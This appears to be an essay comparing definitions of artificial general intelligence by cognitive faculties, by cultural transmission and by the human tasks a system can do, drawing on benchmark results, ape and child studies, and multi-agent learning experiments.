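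Some of the zeros hide progress. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as mentally folding shapes, interpreting charts and reading clocks. One is SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that on a subset of SPACE, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could process images, scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 closed more than half the gap between GPT-4o and the human average, but it got the same zero for visual reasoning as GPT-4, which could not process images. The benchmark results are therefore more useful milestones for visual reasoning than the points in the AGI score.

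The pass marks also set different standards for the "well-educated adult". Full marks in science require the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at school for university credit. About a fifth of test-takers or fewer get that grade. For induction, the test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, grids of shapes with one piece missing. A system gets no marks if it scores below the human median, half marks from there to the 90th percentile, and full marks above that. For speed, it gets full marks if it matches the average well-educated adult. A machine as good as that average adult at everything would therefore get full marks for speed but probably half marks for induction. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across all domains, which is more than having a college degree.

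"A Definition of AGI" weights each faculty equally to reward breadth, and accepts that other weights would be reasonable. It also recommends publishing the score for each faculty, because a system could score 90% in total and still be unable to retain anything new.

### Why memory storage scored zero

A language model learns during training, when its developers adjust its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. The weights then normally stay fixed. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its *context window*, the text and other material it can process at one time. When the user starts a new session, the model can no longer use that material unless it is added again.

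The storage tests use this. A tester presents information in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Between the sessions, the system has 48 hours' worth of other experiences in most tests and a week's worth in some. It might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, use a cipher it learned by name, or keep applying a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder. For a list of 10 to 20 words, it must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all the storage tests.

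In ordinary use the weakness is less obvious because developers and users work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortions* for workarounds that use a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another. The main example is putting everything a model might need, such as all the code of a software project, into a very long context window, so that the model seems to remember the project. But processing such long contexts takes a lot of computation, the model may fail to attend to the right parts, and the method does not scale to work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

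The other example is internet or database search, which makes models less likely to invent facts. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, search compensates for two weaknesses: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable record of its own experiences. Someone who judges the model only with search switched on may miss both.

People also use notebooks and search engines, so it isn't obvious that a workaround should count against a machine. The best reason to count it is that a workaround can fail under conditions the test did not include. A model that handles a one-day project by rereading everything may break down on a three-month one. But if it still worked at three months, calling its method a contortion would criticize how the system works, not what it can do.

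Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott think storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and they expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others. They think the breakthrough would be about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, and that it might involve lasting updates to a model's weights. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

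### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The taxonomy that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 has ten entries, which overlap only partly with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight of the entries are basic faculties, and the last two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it includes | Closest match in Hendrycks and colleagues |
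|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sight, hearing, text, and combining the senses | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Text, speech, movement, computer control, internal thoughts | Writing, voice, image generation, moving a pointer |
| Attention | Staying focused, ignoring distractions, noticing changes | No domain |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, practice or watching others | No domain; memory storage covers part |
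| Memory | Facts, events, skills, intentions, and useful forgetting | General knowledge, memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, finding the best explanation, analogy, calculation | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging one's confidence, noticing errors | No domain; tests for invented facts cover part |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks, working memory | Working memory, planning, card sorting |
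| Problem solving | Unfamiliar puzzles, algorithms, everyday problems, scientific discovery | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics, common sense |
| Social cognition | Reading social cues, inferring beliefs, cooperating, negotiating, persuading | No domain; a 2% test of inferring beliefs and some other items |

Some of the additions reflect the wider range of evidence. For example, Burnell and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, who found that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a skill for analysing patterns. This is a reason to separate memory for skills from memory for facts and events. The evidence comes from observing which abilities survive an injury, rather than from comparing scores among healthy people.

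Metacognition is probably the most important faculty that DeepMind's taxonomy adds to those in *A Definition of AGI*. *A Definition of AGI* classifies inventing a historical event as a failure of memory retrieval. But if the system never stored the relevant fact, better retrieval would not help, and it should admit that it doesn't know. That requires *confidence calibration*, the ability to judge how likely one's answer is to be correct, which DeepMind's taxonomy places under metacognition. The two classifications therefore suggest different remedies for invented facts.

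Social cognition also has a much larger place in DeepMind's list. Hendrycks and colleagues spread interpersonal skills across their domains, putting empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial expressions under vision. Their dedicated social test measures whether a system can infer beliefs, such as whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. Burnell and colleagues, in DeepMind's list, also include negotiation, persuasion and deception, and note that the last two could be harmful. A system that infers beliefs well could still be very bad at negotiating.

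The lists also differ on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a domain worth as much as mathematics, and they count the time a system spends thinking against it. GPT-5 earned three of the domain's ten points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. In the DeepMind taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate property to measure across all ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their approach is more sensible. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, running the same model on faster chips could add several points to its AGI score without it learning to do anything new. Speed still matters for many uses, and Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to identify hazards in time.

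DeepMind's taxonomy, by Burnell and colleagues, is broader, but Hendrycks and colleagues went further in applying theirs. Burnell and colleagues describe how to compare systems with a sample of adults but give profiles only for hypothetical systems. Tests barely existed for half of the faculties on their list. When they published the taxonomy, they also announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

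### The weak domains in 2026

Models newer than GPT-5 would presumably score higher than its 57%, but in August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition also played little part in the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, disputed Jensen Huang's announcement. But according to the consultancy Forrester's blog post *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), Marcus then turned to ten requirements from a bet of his. Forrester considers several of these closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

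Inventing facts is the weakness with the clearest recent figures. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures it with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining, which it calls the *hallucination rate*. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%, although it invented answers to only 20% of all the questions.

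In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. These figures can't be converted directly into the AGI score, because Hendrycks and colleagues award four points for a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions, without tools. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 failed by a wide margin, inventing answers to more than 30% of the questions. That is a share of all the questions, whereas Astra's 51% is a share only of those it could not answer correctly, so the two numbers do not show which model invents more.

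A model that knows little can also achieve a low hallucination rate by being cautious. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero and would also meet the SimpleQA pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this, because such a program would score nothing for general knowledge. But a hallucination rate used as a milestone still needs an accuracy figure beside it. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at that time was 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

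There is less evidence on visual reasoning. In 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o but still below the human average. In 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents with tables, charts and footnotes. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 28.2%. These low scores are only weak evidence that models still have trouble seeing, because an answer gets no credit if it misses even one of the experts' criteria, and a model might fail because it overlooked an exclusion in the text. Astra's much higher score on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 suggests that it can handle much of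 what appears on a screen.

As for memory across sessions, Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that many current systems still learned only during training or within their context. A system that writes notes to a file and rereads them at the start of each session could score well on memory under their definition and zero under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and ask only how well it keeps track of information over time, so notes that work would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools but do not specify whether a built-in notebook is one. They suggest that a real solution would be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and they deny that fetching facts from a database can replace an integrated memory.

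### Whether human faculties fit machines

Psychologists developed these categories by studying people, and a machine's abilities may not fit them. A score for "working memory" or "visual processing" could then combine several unrelated abilities, or measure only part of one that is split between categories. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 provide some evidence of this.

GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, in tasks such as finding the missing letter in "do_r". A person who can write a good essay can nearly always spell "door". Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can understand a word without direct access to its spelling. Burnell and colleagues therefore list text perception as a separate kind of perception. People do not have it, because they take in text through sight or touch.

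Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they receive the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. The logic is the same in both versions, so the picture version seems to measure visual perception more than reasoning. They cite similar evidence from Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, on which an engineer found that enlarging the grids alone caused a large drop in performance. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by scoring the written and visual versions of Raven's separately. But they count both as induction, so a system with perfect reasoning but poor visual perception still loses marks for reasoning.

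The line between learning and memory is also hard to apply to language models. Burnell and colleagues classify failing to update one's knowledge as a failure of learning, and losing something already learned as a failure of memory. A model that uses a phone number correctly for an hour and has no trace of it in the next session seems to have learned the number and forgotten it. But its weights never changed, so one could equally say that it learned nothing. Many experiments help distinguish the two failures in people, but for the model the answer depends on whether the context window counts as part of its memory.

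Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the objection. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, but they do not assume this holds for AI, which is one reason they give such reasoning the same weight as the other abilities. They also acknowledge that most tasks use several abilities at once. But they resist the conclusion that machine intelligence is too jagged to understand, and attribute that appearance to contortions.

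Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably do not matter for machines, and they expect machines to develop abilities outside their taxonomy. One of their examples of an ability that people lack is generating images directly. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise that people need tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture, but they still award three points for generating images and video, as a stand-in for imagination. Burnell and colleagues avoid some of these problems by classifying what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. For instance, they do not separate short-term from long-term memory, because that distinction comes from how the human brain works.

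These replies adequately defend the lists as checklists. If the standard for general intelligence is what people can do, a system that cannot recall yesterday's conversation falls short, whatever its internal structure. The objection is stronger against using a profile as a diagnosis. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest components limit its overall power. GPT-6 Astra does not fit this comparison well, because a serious weakness in one faculty evidently did not keep another from coming close to the top of its scale. It earned nearly full marks on the research mathematics of FrontierMath Tier 4 but guessed at about half of the factual questions it could not answer.

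Burnell and colleagues make the more modest claim that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that cannot plan, for example, should struggle with long tasks with many steps. They call this a hypothesis and say that researchers still have to demonstrate the links between faculties and practical performance. Until someone does, a higher score for attention or social cognition will show that a machine is closer to human performance in that faculty, but not how much more it can do as a result.

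## Defining general intelligence by cultural transmission

In Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy, watching others is one way of learning, and social cognition is one of ten faculties. Some psychologists and anthropologists give both a much larger role. They argue that people can handle so many kinds of problem mainly because they learn solutions from one another, and that a person could solve few of these problems by reasoning alone. *Cultural transmission* is the passing of knowledge and skills between individuals by observation, imitation or teaching. On this view, a machine has general intelligence when it can learn from others, improve on what it learned and pass the result on.

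### The argument from culture

The argument starts from the observation that capable people do badly without inherited knowledge. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes nineteenth-century explorers trapped in parts of Australia and the Arctic. According to OpenEvo's summary, *Lost explorers*, they died from disease or from lack of food, water or shelter in places where hunter-gatherers had lived for thousands of years.

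One such expedition set out in 1860, when Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European crossing of the Australian interior. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, they and a companion, John King, ran out of food on the way back and became stranded at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people seemed to thrive. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a clover-like fern, and the explorers began gathering and eating it themselves. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says the explorers did not know they had to soak the seed, while the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* says they ate the plant raw. In both accounts, they copied the Yandruwandha in eating nardoo but left out the step that made it safe. Burke and Wills died. King went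 to find the Yandruwandha, who looked after him for months until a relief party arrived.

Nobody in 1860 knew about vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha didn't need to as long as they followed a procedure that worked. The story is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the BBC also blames poor leadership and bad planning for the expedition's failure. Burke also thought Aboriginal people inferior, which must have made him less willing to learn from them. And we can't tell from a collection of failures how often explorers coped.

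Somebody still had to develop the procedure. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares such progress to a *ratchet*, a wheel that turns only forwards. People copy a technique faithfully enough for it to survive, someone improves it, and the next learners copy the improved version. Over many generations this produces *cumulative culture*, the tools, languages and institutions that no individual could invent alone. *The SocialAI school* adds that, in Tomasello's view, this inheritance also changes how people think. For example, a child who has learned a language can learn many other things from instruction.

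The ratchet needs invention to produce improvements and faithful copying to keep them from being lost when their inventors die. Tomasello and his colleagues conclude that humans differ from other apes mainly in an early skill at learning from others, and that most other human abilities develop from it.

### Apes and young children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) calls this the *cultural intelligence hypothesis* and tests it against the simpler idea that humans have more intelligence of every kind. If the simpler idea is right, young children should beat apes at all sorts of tasks. Under the cultural hypothesis, there should be an age, before reading and school, when children are no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with others.

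Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. Each participant spent three to five hours on tasks such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities, copying a solution and working out what someone was trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
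|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks and did about half as well on the social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. However, social learning accounts for about 25 points of the 38-point gap on the social tasks, and the social learning score comes from only three trials per participant. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes a task with food inside a tube. The children followed the experimenter's example, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

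Although children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, they differed on some of them. Children did better on three of the four causality tasks, though chimpanzees did far better on the fourth, which involved using a stick to pull in a reward (74% against 23%). Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

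Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this study among nine that they think cannot separate the effects of species and circumstances. The apes were 3 to 21 years old, lived in institutions and took the tests in cages. The children had grown up in families where people pointed things out to them every day. In an older study that Leavens and colleagues re-examine, apes as a group were worse than children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children.

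The cages are a weak explanation for these results because they should also have lowered the chimpanzees' scores on physical tasks. Practice with pointing is a better explanation because it would help only with social tasks. If upbringing explains part of the gap, the case for an inborn human skill is weaker. But learning from others would matter just as much, because apes raised in a human culture would have gained an ability that other apes lacked.

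The physical tasks may also be too coarse to measure differences in physical reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and apes all score alike, the tie between children and chimpanzees may mean less than it seems to.

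### Machines that learn from a demonstrator

DeepMind's "Cultural General Intelligence Team" applied the idea to machines. In their 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, they call cultural evolution "arguably the fastest known intelligence-generating process". They wanted to build an agent that could learn from a person in real time, as a step towards populations of agents with their own culture.

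The published version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), describes a task in which an agent moves around a simulated landscape that contains coloured spheres. The agent gains a point for entering a sphere in the right order and loses one for a mistake, but nobody tells it the order. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. Sometimes a demonstrator who knows the order is present. The agent learned by trial and error from its own rewards, without recordings of people.

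To measure transmission, Bhoopchand and colleagues scored the agent on new tasks under three conditions: with the demonstrator present throughout (A_full), present only for the first half (A_half), and absent (A_solo). E is the demonstrator's score.

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) ÷ E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) ÷ E

Suppose the demonstrator scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that can only follow scores 20 when the demonstrator stays and 10 when it leaves halfway, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that remembers the order and carries on alone scores 20 both times, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the demonstrator gets 0.

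In a simple world with four spheres, the agent first learned to move around, then to follow the demonstrator (a transmission score of 0.75), and then to remember the demonstration (close to 1). Its transmission score then fell back towards 0 while its points kept rising, because it had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the demonstrator. Agents that trained without a demonstrator never learned to earn points, so imitation seems to have been a necessary stage on the way to independent discovery. The transmission score cannot serve as a milestone by itself, because an agent that cannot earn points and a fully independent one both get 0, and only their points distinguish them.

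Agents trained in more complex worlds did depend on what they had seen. Every correct order also works in reverse, so the researchers varied the direction of the demonstration to see which one the agent chose. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the demonstrated direction. It also kept scoring well for several rounds after the demonstrator left. But when the demonstrator used a wrong order, the agent copied that too and kept following it once it was alone. In training it had met only near-perfect demonstrators, so it had never needed to judge whom to copy.

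The only human demonstrator was a member of the team, and every task involved navigation. It is also unclear whether the agent learned the order of the spheres or just memorised a route. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that a later study could test this by moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves.

### Accumulation over generations

Learning from one demonstrator is not enough for a cultural ratchet, in which improvements accumulate across generations. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) set a standard for such accumulation. Several generations of agents learn in turn, and each can watch the one before. Accumulation succeeds if the last generation outperforms a single agent that has learned alone for as long as all the generations combined. Because total experience is the same, extra practice cannot explain the result.

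Their agents met this standard on three small tasks: predicting a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in a hidden order on a grid, and finding a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. In one version of the digit task, agents that had learned from just one earlier generation beat a lone agent trained for as long as five generations combined. Agents did best with imperfect teachers. They relied on copying and explored too little when teachers were too accurate, and did not learn to copy when teachers were too erratic.

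Part of the advantage arose because the lone agent stuck to an early strategy. Resetting part of its network helped even without generations, although combining resets with generations worked best. The researchers also selected the best member of each generation for the next to learn from, a choice that people in a real culture have to make for themselves.

Language models can hand down knowledge in writing. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules and invented names, so that models could not recall the answers from training. A player could earn up to five marks in each life. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. Models given a note written by the designer played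 almost perfectly, so the notes had enough space for the rules.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 marks with no information, 4.12 in the later lives of a chain and 4.57 in the later lives of a single agent. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all six models. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. The chains improved, but at roughly half the speed of a single agent with a memory, so they would fail Cook and colleagues' standard.

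The notes kept most of what was known but gained new facts slowly. When one of Astra's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 87% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 15% of the time. Liu attributes the slow gain to rules that take several lives to notice, since each writer had seen only one life and the previous note. Letting the writer consult the full record of earlier lives, while keeping the 300-character limit on notes, recovered 82% of Astra's loss on the ten worlds where the loss was largest. This supports systems like the one in Kim, He and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, which keeps records of agents' work in a shared repository for other agents to search.

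People may be better than Liu's agents at cultural transmission. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, which Liu used as a model, chains of people learned unfamiliar video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the comparison is rough, because the human players had two lives each and Liu's agents met a new layout every time.

Liu's agents wrote notes when asked. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents share information without being told to. Five copies of a model each had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions from eight test points per function. They were told about a message board but were not instructed to use it. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect and always answering zero earns about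 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. The other ten models gained little or nothing, and some never posted. Five agents could pool up to 40 test points per function by sharing, so these gains came from combining observations rather than building on the work of earlier generations.

There is less evidence of a machine culture that keeps developing. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations, and the most successful half of each generation advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The design cannot rule out that newcomers simply drifted towards strategies they already favoured. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents a simulated world in which language-model agents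 built institutions and reused one another's artifacts, provided that their abilities were limited and their environment put them under pressure. Such reuse is a sign of culture, but it does not establish that the agents achieved more than one could have alone.

### Large models as cultural technologies

These experiments treat machines as learners and teachers. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think this is the wrong way to see today's large models. On their view, a model is a channel for cultural transmission rather than a participant in it. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. A large model does something similar with text and images, and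 lets people reorganise the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass between minds, as sound recording did.

Farrell and colleagues say that agents act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates and set themselves new goals. They argue that large models only sample and generate text and images, have no conception of truth, and will not become agents if given more data and computing power. They also argue that cultural technologies would be useless without people who innovate. They accept that an artificial system could have these abilities some day. A follow-up from May 2026, *AI as Social Technology*, still calls it a "category error" to think that large models are on their way to becoming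 agents with motives of their own.

The claim about building and revising models now looks too strong. Liu's worlds had rules and names that no training text contained, yet Astra reached the goal in 82% of its later lives when it could remember the earlier ones. It had to form ideas about an unfamiliar world and correct them to do that. The point about truth is partly right, since Astra still often guesses when it lacks a fact. But its improvement over its predecessor suggests that models can get better at declining to answer.

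The claim about goals has held up better. Eichhorn and colleagues' agents decided for themselves whether to post messages, but in pursuit of a score the researchers had set.

One can also accept the description and reject the conclusion. If Tomasello and Henrich are right, people also get most of their abilities from others, so a model's dependence on human writing can't by itself disqualify it as intelligent. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) calls generative AI mechanised tradition but grants that human culture is "also pretty formulaic". The definition depends on whether a system can add to the tradition, which experiments can test.

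### Six steps from copying to accumulation

The cultural definition suggests a series of six milestones.

| Step | Test | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Choose the option that the demonstrator showed | 100% of completed cycles in 1,000 trials (Bhoopchand and colleagues) |
| Retain | Carry on after the demonstrator leaves, for a transmission score above 0.75 | Close to 1 during training in a simple world (Bhoopchand and colleagues) |
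| Transfer | Use what was learned in a new situation | 4.6 to 5.0 marks out of 5 after reading the rules (Liu); no result for demonstrations |
| Improve | Do better than the teacher | Agents beat their imperfect teachers at digit sequences (Cook and colleagues) |
| Pass on | Keep the gains from experience when a successor has only a note | 52% to 81% of the gains, depending on the model (Liu) |
| Accumulate | Beat a lone agent with the same total experience | Success on three small tasks (Cook and colleagues); language-model chains fell short (Liu) |

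The evidence only partly supports this order of milestones. DeepMind's agent learned first to follow a demonstrator, then to remember what it had been shown, and then to do the task alone. But chimpanzees were much better than children at using a stick and much worse at copying, so an animal can be good at solving a problem without being good at imitation. Liu's agents also worked out rules without a teacher and then passed them on.

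A machine that discovered everything for itself would fail the first step, although it could score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Defenders of the cultural definition could reply that no known creature has become generally intelligent that way. This is a good reason to expect machines to need culture, but not to include culture in the definition of general intelligence.

The biggest gap is at the top of the series, because cumulative culture is supposed to produce things that no individual could invent alone, and none of these tests measures that. In Liu's worlds, the designer already knows the rules, and a single agent with a good memory learns them faster than a chain does. A test of this would need a problem on which a single system stops improving however long it works, while a succession of systems keeps getting better. Most of the steps also lack a human baseline on the same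 task. A baseline would be fairly easy to get for passing on and accumulating, because people can play Liu's worlds through a graphical interface.

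## Defining general intelligence by the human tasks a system can do

Many people who build or pay for AI care more about what work it can do than about how it acquired its abilities, as in the cultural definition, or which abilities it has, as in the faculty definitions. For them, a machine has general intelligence when it can do most of the tasks people do, about as well as the people who do them. Definitions of this kind differ in which tasks they count, which people they use for comparison, and how they grade partial success.

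### Jobs and economically valuable work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an *employment test* to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes by seeming human in conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this test as more demanding than tests that require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house or earn a university degree.

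Nilsson also wanted the test to measure progress, and in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he suggests using the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. This gives the definition its own intermediate milestones, but measured progress depends on whether one counts jobs or tasks. Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten tasks. System A can do nine of the ten tasks in every job, and system B can do every task in three jobs and nothing else. A can do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs, while B can do 30% of both.

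OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems to *outperform* humans at "most economically valuable work", which is a higher standard than doing acceptable work. The systems must also be "highly autonomous", so one that needs a person to check every step would presumably not count, however good its results. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by hours worked, wages paid or kinds of work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the definition to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and considers this clearly unmet in early 2026.

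Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, see two problems with the charter's wording. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value, although they can contribute to it indirectly, for example through book sales. The wording also seems to require that somebody deploy the system, but a machine might be able to do valuable work and never do it for legal or social reasons. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

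### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is *performance*, how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is *generality*, the range of tasks it does at that standard.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
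| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

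A "skilled adult" is someone who has the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

Level 2, Competent AGI, is harder to reach than it sounds, because a system has to match the average practitioner in most fields at once. No individual person can do that. An accountant at the 50th percentile of the profession probably can't translate Portuguese or diagnose a rash. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare a system with a single well-educated adult.

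Morris and colleagues assessed the leading language models in September 2023 and found them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. This made the models Emerging AGI overall. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 assessment with its date and examples. Because the revision contains no new assessment of 2025 models, Todd gives it too much weight in citing it as evidence that AI had still only reached the Emerging level. Since 2023, mathematics has become one of the strongest areas of systems like GPT-6 Astra.

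The placement is hard to update because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or decide how many count as "most". They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not consistent across all tasks either. A system at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and worse than an unskilled person on the rest would be an Exceptional AGI if "most" meant more than half, but would not reach Emerging if it meant 90%.

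The grid can still clarify disputes in which people use "AGI" for different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's early description of AGI at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. They put autonomy on a separate scale because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

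### Grading tasks by how long they take people

Percentiles measure how well a system does a task. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading systems by the length of the tasks they can do. Suppose human experts may spend a fixed time, *t*, on each task. A system that outperforms the majority of them at most cognitive tasks is then a *t-AGI*.

| Time *t* | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
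| 1 second | Recognise an object; judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text; look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam; write a short article; diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal; develop a new app |
| 1 month | Supervise a large project; write an operating system |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

The time limit applies to the people. Ngo mostly leaves aside how long the machine runs or how many copies work on the task, because he expects the main obstacle to be whether it can do the task at all. He extends the scale to groups, so a superintelligence might be a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. In 2023, he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

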